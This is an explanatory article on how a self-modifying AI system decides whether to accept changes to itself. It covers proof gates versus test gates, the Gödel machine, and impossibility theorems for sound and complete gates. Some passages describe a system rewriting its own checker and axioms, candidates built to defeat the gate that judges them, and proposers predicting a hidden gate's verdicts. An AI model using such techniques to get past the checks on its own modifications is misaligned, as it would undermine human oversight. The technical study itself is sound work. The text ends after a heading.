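# Proof or testing: how an AI system can decide whether to accept a change to itself

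## How a system decides whether to change itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change parts of itself, such as its source code, the standing instructions it gives a language model, or the weights of its neural network. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when the system changes itself repeatedly and each version produces the next. The system needs a rule for deciding which changes to install. It can require a mathematical proof that a change has some stated good property, but then it can reject helpful changes because it found no proof. It can instead run the changed version and accept it if it does well, which can let in changes that only looked good in the trial.

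Suppose a program sorts long lists with bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. On a million entries, this can take about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, needs at most about 20 million. The program has a merge sort routine available and can overwrite its own code. Switching is probably right, but the usual form of merge sort needs spare memory and can be slower on very short lists, and a bug in the new code could corrupt everything the program sorts from then on.

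### The loop and its parts

The version now running is the incumbent, and a modified version that might replace it is a candidate. The proposer generates candidates. It can be a procedure that lists all short programs in order, random mutation, or a language model. It receives the incumbent, often with a record of the incumbent's past performance, and returns a candidate. The gate then receives both versions and accepts or rejects the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round; otherwise, the incumbent stays in place.

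*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a function V(p, q) of an incumbent p and a candidate q, which returns 1 to accept the candidate and 0 to reject it. The paper requires V to halt on every pair, which is a real restriction because a candidate is a program and may run forever. Its examples of gates include a test suite, a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) and a reward model (a neural network that scores outputs).

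*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all these parts. A language model with 27 billion parameters does household tasks in a text simulation. Between stretches of work, the same model serves as proposer. It reads its own record, in which about a third of the steps ended without an action because the reply hit the length limit, and writes an edit to a single array of its weights. The model then compares its edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. Any edit it selects must also pass one confirmation test on 256 held-out tasks.

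Only one edit from four such sessions was accepted, and it raised the completion rate on fresh tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. In another session, an edit raised the completion rate in the model's own small tests, but it was rejected because the rise was not confirmed on the reserved tasks. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, wrote an edit without running any tests, and that edit was rejected at the confirmation step. Fan and colleagues call the result recursive self-improvement. It is good evidence that the loop can run end to end, but only weak evidence that improvements build on each other, because just one edit was accepted.

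### Sound and complete gates

A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that has it. Suppose the property is improvement, and J(p) stands for how good program p really is. Then Moser and colleagues' definitions read:

- Sound: for all p and q, if V(p, q) = 1 then J(q) > J(p).
- Complete: for all p and q, if J(q) > J(p) then V(p, q) = 1.

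Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a bad change, but it leaves the program with bubble sort for good. If the gate instead accepts everything, it is complete, because it never turns away an improvement, but it will also install a routine that loses half the list. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes the reject-everything gate in its experiments as a comparison, because an error rate means little unless one also knows how many real improvements got through and what resources the checking took.

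Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete for improvement across all programs. They recover a version of both guarantees by fixing limits on running time and the number of candidates in advance, but the guarantees then cover only the score measured within those limits. A practical gate therefore gives up some soundness, some completeness, or both. A proof gate, which accepts a change only after a checker has verified a formal proof, stays sound relative to its axioms but gives up completeness. An ordinary test gate gives up some of each, because chance results in a trial can lead it to accept a bad candidate or reject a good one.

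### What a proof is, and why checking one is easy

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. The axioms are statements accepted without proof, and the rules determine which new statements follow from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For example, a rule yields "this list is in order" from "every list with one entry is in order" and "this list has one entry". This is the first step in proving that merge sort works.

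Proofs can be about programs because axioms can describe the machine that runs them. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of an axiom that the instruction pointer, the register that marks the machine's place in its program, advances by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump. With enough such axioms, a proof can follow a routine through memory and establish what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.

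A proof checker is a program that reads a proof from top to bottom and confirms each line. Checking requires no insight, and the program can be short for a given formal system. Finding a proof is harder because the prover must choose which axiom to bring in and which rule to apply at every step. If ten moves are available at each step and the shortest proof takes twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences to consider. A machine that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all, while the checker reads only twenty lines. Schmidhuber points out that brute-force search takes time exponential in the size of the proof. Good provers do far better than brute force on many problems, but finding a proof still takes more work than checking it.

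Since the checker can catch any false step, the source of the proof does not have to be trustworthy. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases its whole case on this, arguing that people could demand proofs even from AI systems whose motives they doubt, and check them on cheap, reliable hardware. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes the same division of labour for ordinary software. A human writes the specification, a formal statement of what the proof must establish. An AI system returns both code and proof, and the human needs only a small checker to verify them.

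Testing covers only the cases that are run. A computer can try merge sort on all 3,628,800 orders of ten different entries, but twenty entries have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which is far too many to try. A proof by induction on the length of the list covers every length. However, a test runs on the actual machine, with any memory delays and faults that the axioms left out.

### Four properties a gate may have to establish

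The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on what it has to prove. Discussions of "provably good" changes often leave this vague, although the phrase can refer to at least four different properties.

The most modest property to prove is same behaviour, which means that the candidate returns what the incumbent would have returned on every input. For the two sorting routines, this means the same entries in the same order, including ties. A computer science student can write the proof, which requires no facts about the outside world. However, a gate that accepted only candidates with unchanged behaviour would allow tidier and faster code but would never allow the system to become better at anything else.

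If higher performance means fewer steps for the same output, the proof again requires counting operations in the code. If it means a better score on a range of tasks, the proof needs premises about which tasks will come up and how the system will handle them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent (a language model that reads, writes and runs code). A tool that suits one model and set-up may confuse another, even though more tools would seem to help. Nobody has axioms about a large neural network that offer a practical way to prove whether the tool will help, so one has to run the agent to find out. The edit that Fan and colleagues' model made to its own weights also has to be tested for this reason.

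Higher expected future utility is even harder to establish. Utility is a number for everything the system is supposed to achieve over its remaining lifetime, minus the resources it uses. Schmidhuber's proof gate requires a proof that installing the candidate now has higher expected utility than keeping the incumbent, which would go on searching and might find something better later. In the sorting case, this depends on how often the program will sort and how long it will run. Wu and colleagues state that statistical evidence of a higher score on a declared set of tasks does not settle this comparison.

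Yet the larger comparison is sometimes easy. A proof only has to show which utility is greater, without computing either one. In Schmidhuber's example, which is close to the sorting case, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is surely worth the brief time it takes to make the change. This is easy to judge because the change doesn't affect the subroutine's results, so only the time saved and the time spent need to be compared. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target, that the change will not make things worse.

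The last property is that the candidate breaches no safety condition, such as "never use more than two gigabytes of memory" or "never write to the files that hold the gate". A candidate can meet these conditions without being any better, and it can breach them even if it has the other properties. Merge sort, for example, may return the right answer quickly and still exceed the memory limit. Safety conditions that concern only the program and its machine can often be proved, but others concern the outside world. *Provably safe systems* argues that physical, digital and even social systems can have precise formal models, which would make guardrails on an AI system's actions provable. This claim is uncontroversial for memory limits but ambitious for social systems.

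### Where the question came from

Schmidhuber's 2003 report introduced the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved the rewrite useful. His earlier success-story algorithm used testing instead. It let a learner modify itself, then later undid any modifications that weren't followed by a lasting acceleration in reward. He considered the proof-based design much more powerful in theory because the older method only measured usefulness after the fact.

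Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for proof on safety grounds in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He drew on chip design, where engineers prove a circuit correct because they cannot patch it after manufacture. He argued that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, and that an AI system that changes itself many times would need that reliability to keep its goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) then studied agents that approve building successors much like themselves.

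All this stayed mostly theoretical until language models could write usable changes to the programs around them. Since then, practice has moved to testing, largely without bounds on error. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, replaced the proof with benchmark results. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) groups it with similar systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent, which differ in what gets edited and what does the editing. *PACE* (2026) observes that such systems choose changes by an empirical score and install them on "unguarded point estimates", meaning they take a measured average at face value.

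### Does requiring proof constrain optimisation too much?

Zhang and colleagues think it is impossible in practice, without restrictive assumptions, to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial, so a system that waits for proofs will hardly change. Schmidhuber had answered this objection long before, saying that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes that worked when tried, and the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 do the same.

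A better defence of the proof requirement is that the system decides what to propose, so it can favour changes that are easy to reason about, and the gate does not have to handle arbitrary programs. Whether the requirement is tolerable then depends on whether enough of the valuable changes have a provable form, and on which property must be proved. Zhang and colleagues' objection concerns proof of benefit, whereas *Provably safe systems* mainly calls for proof of safety, so one can accept both positions. Testing also has a drawback, because the small chance of wrongly accepting each change adds up over many changes.

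The quantity at stake is search power: how good the accepted changes are that a system finds with a given amount of computation. A rough count shows what moves it. Let C be the computation available, g the cost of generating a candidate and v the cost of judging it. Let f be the fraction of candidates that are real improvements, and a the chance that the gate accepts a real improvement. If these stay constant, a run installs about

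C × f × a / (g + v)

real improvements. With b for the chance of accepting a candidate that is no improvement, it also installs about C × (1 − f) × b / (g + v) duds. A proof of improvement brings b to zero, relative to the axioms, and usually lowers a. Its effect on v can go either way. A long hunt for a proof costs more than a quick test, but Schmidhuber points out that a proof can also replace a very long test, and for behaviour that would take the machine's whole lifetime to try out it may be the only option. The count ignores how large each improvement is, which matters a good deal if the provable ones tend to be small.

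Comparisons with three other methods help to estimate these quantities. Generate-and-test search uses its computation to run candidates and keeps those that score well, so it shows what a system can find without proofs and which flawed changes it accepts along with the good ones. Proof search with limited computation gives each candidate a fixed amount for finding its proof, so a real and provable improvement can still fail because the computation ran out. Optimisation under a constraint requires proof only of a safety condition, then chooses among the candidates that pass by their measured performance. The performance lost by requiring proof is then the difference between the best candidate the search could have found and the best one it could also prove safe.

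## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine may overwrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the change raises expected utility over its remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's proofs are also self-referential, because they are about the program that searches for them.

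### Two programs running side by side

The machine's software, p, starts with two parts that run at the same time. One part, the solver, does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and need not be very good at it. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber suggests starting with Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. The other part, the proof searcher, keeps producing programs that would rewrite p, each paired with an attempted proof that running the program now is worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the rewriting program *switchprog*. The searcher is therefore both proposer and gate, and the candidate is the version of p that *switchprog* would produce.

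In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build the Gödel machine. Steunebrink adds a scheduler as a third part, because something has to divide the processor's time between the other two. The searcher can also rewrite the scheduler.

The machine has a single life of T time steps, and its usual goal is to maximise

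u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the full contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, time is the current step and r(τ) is the reward received at step τ. E_μ is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, when the environment follows the probability distribution μ. The designer may not know μ, but has to specify a set M of distributions that contains it. The design also works with other goals that can be stated formally, such as getting the best result in the worst case.

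### The axioms

A proof about future reward needs premises about everything that affects the reward. Schmidhuber puts six groups of axioms into the initial software:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the memory.
- Reward axioms fix the cost of each instruction and the value of each input that counts as reward or punishment. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
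- Environment axioms restrict how the outside world can respond to the machine's outputs. They define the set M.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and statistics, along with rules for handling strings of bits.
- Initial-state axioms record what the memory held at the first step, including the code of p.
- Utility axioms define u.

Schmidhuber explains that p can contain a complete description of itself without becoming infinitely long, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

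### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher runs programs called proof techniques, and it initially gives each one a share of the time that depends on a preset probability. A proof technique can read any part of the memory and do ordinary calculations. To build a proof and act on it, however, it has to use six special instructions:

- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) takes theorems m and n from the proof so far and adds whatever follows from them by inference rule k. If the rule does not apply, the machine stops running that proof technique.
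- delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory, after which the proof technique can no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits from the proof technique's working memory into switchprog, which defines the candidate.
- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the machine's memory and adds their values as a theorem with a time attached.
- check() tests whether the latest theorem has the required form and, if it does, starts the switch.

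Instructions can add a line to a proof only if an axiom, a rule or an observation supports it, so the Gödel machine does not have to check a finished proof separately.

The state2theorem instruction lets a proof use the results of running a program. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. But reading memory takes time, and the reading can change the memory being read. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls the instruction on four bits at step 7,770,000, and the instruction returns a theorem about their values at step 7,775,555. If the bits could change during the reading, the instruction adds nothing to the proof.

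### The target theorem and the switch

Every proof technique is trying to reach a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a time step, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the memory and the environment at that step. Switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0 and triggers the rewrite when it becomes 1. The sign ⊕ means "with this replacement", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the memory at t₁ with switchbit set to 1. The left side is the expected utility from t₁ onwards if switchprog runs, and the right side is the expected utility if p keeps running unchanged.

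The right side includes the benefits of any better switchprog that the old searcher would find later, so switching to a candidate must have higher expected utility than keeping the current program and letting it continue searching.

When check() finds a target theorem, a small built-in routine works out whether there is still time to act before t₁. If there is, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. The theorem refers to a specific time because checking and switching take time, and the machine's state keeps changing meanwhile.

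Switchprog can then overwrite all of p, including the solver, the searcher, the axioms and check(). It cannot change a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs. The design therefore has no trusted checker that candidates are forbidden to alter. Schmidhuber considers this an advantage over earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, in which the proof searcher is fixed and its inefficiencies are permanent. The machine may even replace its utility function or its axioms, but *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) requires a proof under the old ones that the replacement is useful.

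### A small example

Suppose p contains a routine that takes 10 steps per call, and the searcher has come up with a version that takes 6. The machine will call the routine 50,000 more times, and making the switch costs 1,000 steps. (These numbers are invented.) Switching then saves

50,000 × (10 − 6) − 1,000 = 199,000 steps.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the proof has to establish all the facts behind it:

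- Both routines return the same output on every input and have the same effect on the rest of the memory.
- The old routine takes at least 10 steps per call and the new one at most 6.
- Switchprog installs the new routine correctly, damages nothing else and finishes within 1,000 steps.
- More than 250 calls remain. At 4 steps per call, 250 calls pay back the cost of switching, so the proof does not need the exact figure of 50,000.
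- Saving steps raises utility. If the machine would only spend them waiting for its next input, they are worth nothing.
- No other part of p relies on the routine taking 10 steps, as a program that times its outputs might.
- Switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else.

Most people would probably think first of requiring equal outputs on every input, and ordinary program verification can often handle that. The requirement to rule out a benefit from waiting is less familiar. Suppose the searcher would find a 5-step routine after another k calls, whether or not the machine switches now. Switching now saves 4 steps on each of those k calls, but the machine then has to switch twice instead of once, and the extra switch takes 1,000 steps. Switching now is better only if 4k is more than 1,000, so the 5-step routine must be more than 250 calls away.

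If k is 100, waiting saves 248,500 steps in total and switching twice saves 247,900. The target theorem is then false, even though the 6-step routine is better than the old one. To prove the theorem, the machine needs a bound on how soon the searcher could find a better routine. It can in principle derive this bound, because the initial-state axioms contain the searcher's code, but predicting what a search will find may take as long as running the search.

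Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than complete ones. He gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to optimise its route, but it can prove that it should change its plans for the evening and leave now. It can still improve the route later.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem applies to any utility function that can be stated formally. It assumes that the formal system A, which consists of the axioms and inference rules, is consistent. Under this assumption, whenever the machine has proved a target theorem and runs the corresponding switchprog, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

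The proof is short because the target theorem already compares these two options. If waiting were at least as good, the inequality would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not have proved it. But consistency isn't quite enough, because axioms that don't contradict each other can still describe the wrong machine. Suppose an axiom gives the time to read memory as one step, when the actual hardware takes a hundred. The machine could then prove that a routine with many memory reads is faster than the old one, and install it even though it is slower. For the theorem to hold for a real machine, the axioms must also be true of its hardware, initial software and environment.

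The word "global" can also mislead, because the theorem does not imply that the machine has found the best possible program or that it will ever prove a target theorem. If the benefit of a change cannot be proved from the axioms, the machine does not install it. Schmidhuber also states that the optimality is relative to the machine's initial proof searcher. If that searcher is poor, the machine gains little by waiting for it to find a better switchprog, so a mediocre one can be optimal in the theorem's sense.

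### Why one proof also covers later rewrites

The first rewrite might replace the proof searcher with an unreliable one, which could later ruin the machine. The target theorem accounts for this risk because utility adds up rewards until the end of the machine's life, including those that follow later rewrites. Suppose the change in the example saved 199,000 steps but also damaged the searcher, which then installed a rewrite that wasted 500,000. The left side of the target theorem would include both effects, so the change would be 301,000 steps worse than leaving the searcher intact, and the machine could not prove from true axioms that it was worthwhile.

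Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. The machine needs no separate theory of how to improve its way of improving itself, because a proof about lifetime utility already accounts for such improvements. The machine can delete its proof searcher if it proves that doing so is best. This could happen in an environment where reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, forever.

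The drawback is that if switchprog replaces the searcher, the first proof must cover what the new searcher will accept. There are logical limits on what a formal system can prove about the reliability of a successor that uses the same axioms.

### Proofs about uncertain outcomes

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares expected values, and one can prove that a bet is favourable without knowing how it will turn out. The machine is often misread as needing certainty about the world and therefore having no use for test results. In an account for the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber notes that researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments. A machine with a general theorem prover and suitable axioms could do the same. A sample theorem in his technical papers states that, under certain conditions, a particular six-bit input will appear within 15,597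 steps with a probability above 99.8%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the incumbent completes half of its tasks. According to the axioms, a candidate completes either 70% or 40%, with equal probability, and the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. The machine runs 20 trials and the candidate completes 14. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives a probability of about 97.5% that the candidate's completion rate is 70%, so its expected rate is about 69%. If 1,000 tasks remain, switching gains about 190 completed tasks on average, before subtracting any losses from the switch itself.

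The state2theorem instruction can enter the 14 successes into the proof, and the rest follows by calculation. A full proof would also have to show that further trials or further searching would not be better. Every step of the calculation is valid, yet the candidate still has a 2.5% chance of being the bad one. The machine can also prove beforehand that it should run the trials. Schmidhuber points out that an experiment can have positive expected utility even if its outcome later favours the old behaviour.

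So a proof gate can use tests, but it needs axioms that determine how much a test result counts. These axioms are very hard to get right. For example, it would be difficult to justify any particular prior probability that an edit to a large neural network will help. A designer could try to avoid this problem by making M very large, such as the set of all computable distributions, which Schmidhuber mentions. But his sample theorem has to hold for every distribution in M, so a larger M leaves fewer useful statements that hold for all of them. A small M makes proofs easier but is more likely to leave out the real environment.

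Whether a Gödel machine can prove that a change is worthwhile depends on its axioms, even in a case that Schmidhuber presents as easy. The machine starts with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings reward. If the axioms include this fact, a short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing the lever. Without such an axiom, the machine would have to learn about the lever from experience, and would need other axioms to draw conclusions from what it observed. Even when the axioms describe the environment correctly, a proof that a change is worthwhile may be too long to find in the time available.

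Real hardware also makes errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would treat its own computations as probabilistic, so its theorems would hold only with some probability. That seems right, but it weakens the guarantee, because the machine would have a small chance of accepting a bad rewrite even if its axioms are true.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink worked on an implementation at IDSIA, the Swiss AI laboratory where Schmidhuber's group was based. He built a programming system called Sleight, which translates programs written in Scheme into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). A running program can inspect and change its own source code, variables and call stack (the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish), as well as those of other running programs. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that a program could easily cripple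 itself this way but could not crash the virtual machine.

The system divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer in 2013, it had about 50 million chances per second to start inspecting or changing a program. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. Earlier reflective languages were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. Sleight instead uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, so the definition of the machine's behaviour does not go on forever. A Gödel machine requires this because its hardware axioms must describe a definite machine.

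Work on the proofs was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules of Sleight's behaviour in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about. He said the rules were extremely simple, but he saw possible theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem, a result in logic that restricts what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about something that doesn't change, whereas here they would have to reason about a system that included the running theorem prover. He reported no case in which the system had proved a rewrite useful and installed it. The work showed that a program could safely have full access to itself, but not whether it could find the proofs.

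### The case for learning from experience

Steunebrink was already pursuing a second approach. He worked with Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, Eric Nivel and others on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which Schmidhuber co-authored, describes a machine that builds models of itself and its environment as it gains experience. The machine uses these models to pursue its goals in situations that its designers had not fully specified.

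In the interview, Steunebrink doubted that one could write a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results. He thought people would have to spend a lot of time with such systems, test them occasionally as schools test children, and correct them where necessary. He described his work on both approaches as hedging his bets.

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber put the argument more strongly in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They wrote that researchers on self-improvement typically take an agent and a candidate change as given and ask whether the agent can prove the change beneficial and safe. This approach does not address where the change comes from or how to build a system that can evaluate it. They proposed experience-based AI (EXPAI), in which the main question is how to educate a system so that it grows in the right direction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned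 with risks from advanced technology, supported the project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives the recommended grant as $196,650.

Steunebrink had a further objection to relying on proofs, according to a Future of Life Institute article on his work. Designers cannot fully describe a system's environment or foresee every environment it will end up in, and the system will not have the resources to act optimally. If it meets a situation the designers did not describe, the proof may no longer apply.

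The Gödel machine does include a proposer, since its proof techniques write switchprog as well as the proof and can read the machine's past inputs. But the design offers little guidance on which changes are worth trying, and a blind search through programs will mostly produce useless ones. The objection about unforeseen environments is more serious because it applies even if the proof search succeeds. Probabilistic axioms help only if they give the actual environment some weight. Education and occasional tests don't provide a guarantee either, because a system that behaved well throughout its training may still behave badly in a later situation.

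Steunebrink continued to work on formal reasoning. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outline Holon, a system meant to work out the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They argue that a system needs a way to determine whether a desired property will still hold when parts are combined, and they see obvious implications for safety. This aim is narrower than proving that a change raises lifetime utility.

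As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full implementation of the Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, does not require a proof before changing itself.

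## Real improvements that a proof gate rejects

The Gödel machine passes over any useful change that it cannot prove useful. More computing time helps if a proof exists but is too long to find. It does not help if no proof follows from the axioms, and some improvements are always of this kind. Moser and colleagues work out the consequences for gates in general, using a very simple score:

J(p) = 1 if program p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

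A candidate q therefore improves on an incumbent p only if q outputs 1 and p either outputs something else or runs forever.

### A candidate that runs the gate

Theorem 1 states that no gate that always halts is both sound and complete for this score. The proof takes any such gate V and builds a candidate that defeats it. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. On input 0, the candidate q first computes V(p, q), which is the gate's verdict on q itself. There are two cases:

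- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

The candidate needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. Expected reward in a random environment is one example.

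A sound gate has to reject this q. Accepting it would not help, because q is good only because this particular gate rejects it. A second gate with different code could safely accept q, although the second gate would have to reject some other good candidate for the same reason.

### Searchers, coin flips and hidden gates

A searcher has an easier task than judging every candidate. It only has to return one improvement from the proposer's list if the list contains any, and otherwise it may report that it found none. It can also read the proposer's code. Theorem 2 states that, even so, no searcher that always halts can do this correctly for every proposer.

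The proof uses a proposer whose first candidate is q and whose other candidates are all copies of p, which again scores 0. Candidate q runs the searcher on the proposer's code, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. Picking q is therefore a mistake, because q then scores 0, the same as p. If the searcher doesn't pick q, then q is a real improvement and the searcher has to return something, but only copies of p are left.

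Adding randomness doesn't help either. Proposition 1 concerns a gate that flips coins, accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate halts on every sequence of flips, an ordinary program can try all the sequences (1,024 of them for ten flips) and calculate the exact chance of acceptance. If that program accepted whenever the chance was at least one half, it would be sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out. The statistical certificates of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this result because they limit wrong acceptances without guaranteeing that improvements will be found.

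A designer could also hide the gate's code from the proposer, which would make the troublesome candidate harder to build. But the candidate would still exist, and Moser and colleagues note that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones.

### What unlimited proof search still misses

Theorem 1 applies to gates that always reach a verdict, but a proof gate with unlimited time could keep searching without reaching one. It would still miss infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues derive this by comparing the set of pairs (p, q) that the gate can accept with the set of pairs in which q is better than p.

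A program can list the first set. It goes through all finite strings of symbols in order, checks whether each is a valid proof that J(q) > J(p), and prints the pair if it is.

No program can list the second set. Suppose one could, and let q be a program that outputs 1. The pair (p, q) would then appear on the list exactly when p never outputs 1. One could find out whether any given p ever outputs 1 by running p while watching the list, because eventually either p would output 1 or the pair would appear. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

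The two sets therefore differ. A sound gate accepts only real improvements, so the difference consists of improvements that it misses. There are infinitely many of these. If there were only finitely many, a program could add the missed pairs to its list and the list would be complete, which is impossible.

With this score, the proof gate rejects a real improvement only when it lacks a proof that p never outputs 1, because a step-by-step record of q's run proves that q does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) contains an example that can be adapted to show this. Suppose the incumbent p looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The candidate q just outputs 1, so it is an improvement exactly if the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below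 4 × 10^18, but the gate cannot accept q until someone proves the conjecture.

Installing this candidate would do no harm, since 1 is the highest possible score. If the gate required only a proof that the change makes nothing worse, which Schmidhuber allows as an alternative, it could accept the candidate immediately. With this weaker requirement and unlimited time, it would accept every real improvement in J, because a record of q outputting 1 would always be enough. But it would also accept some changes that bring no gain.

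The weaker requirement works because one finished run settles whether a program scores 1. Safety is harder to establish. If a program must never perform some forbidden operation, running it will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite run can rule out a later one. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that requires checkable evidence of safety fails to accept infinitely many safe programs, including one only slightly longer than the gate's own checker. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound gate can never certify the program, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple checkers. None of them certified it, and it did not perform the forbidden operation in any run of 100,000 steps.

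### The connection to Rice and Gödel

Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of the first limit in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can always halt and correctly decide whether a given program has it. "Scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property when the incumbent is fixed. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with arguing in 2012 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. Moser and colleagues add the explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the result on searchers, and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees.

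By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and has a listable set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. "This incumbent never outputs 1" can be one of them. Adding it as an axiom would let the gate accept improvements on that incumbent, but the enlarged system would still be unable to prove infinitely many other true statements.

Schmidhuber accepts this limit and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which a Gödel machine never proves a target theorem and so keeps its initial software forever.

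### A time limit restores both guarantees

Rice's theorem does not cover questions whose answers depend on how a program runs as well as on what it computes. The explainer *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which we can answer by running the program for five steps.

Theorem 3 uses the same idea. Moser and colleagues replace J with a time-limited score J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of candidates to B and the time for generating each one. The searcher runs the incumbent and each candidate for up to T steps, and returns the first candidate with a higher score. The search always finishes and only returns candidates that raise J_T. It always finds an improvement in J_T if there is one among the B candidates and the proposer generates them all in time. The limits can vary from case to case if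 the searcher can calculate them in advance.

The self-referential candidate, q, now fails because it runs out of time. To judge q, the searcher has to run it, but q starts by running the searcher. If q finished within the limit, the searcher would need at least as many steps as q to simulate it, and q would need more steps than the searcher because it runs the searcher and then does something else. These can't both be true, so q does not finish in time. It scores 0, and rejecting it is correct.

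This defence depends on the gate being slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps must take roughly T steps on some of them. He tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program that called the checker to get its verdict and then did the opposite. The checker that ran the program for the full number of steps was right at every limit, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran it for half the steps. A faster gate can avoid such mistakes only by sometimes giving no verdict.

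Exhaustive checking is a form of testing, so under these conditions a test gate has both guarantees, but only for J_T. If a candidate outputs 1 a single step after the limit, the gate rejects it, even if a short proof shows that it will succeed. A series of accepted changes can also raise J_T while the true score falls.

### How much the missed improvements matter

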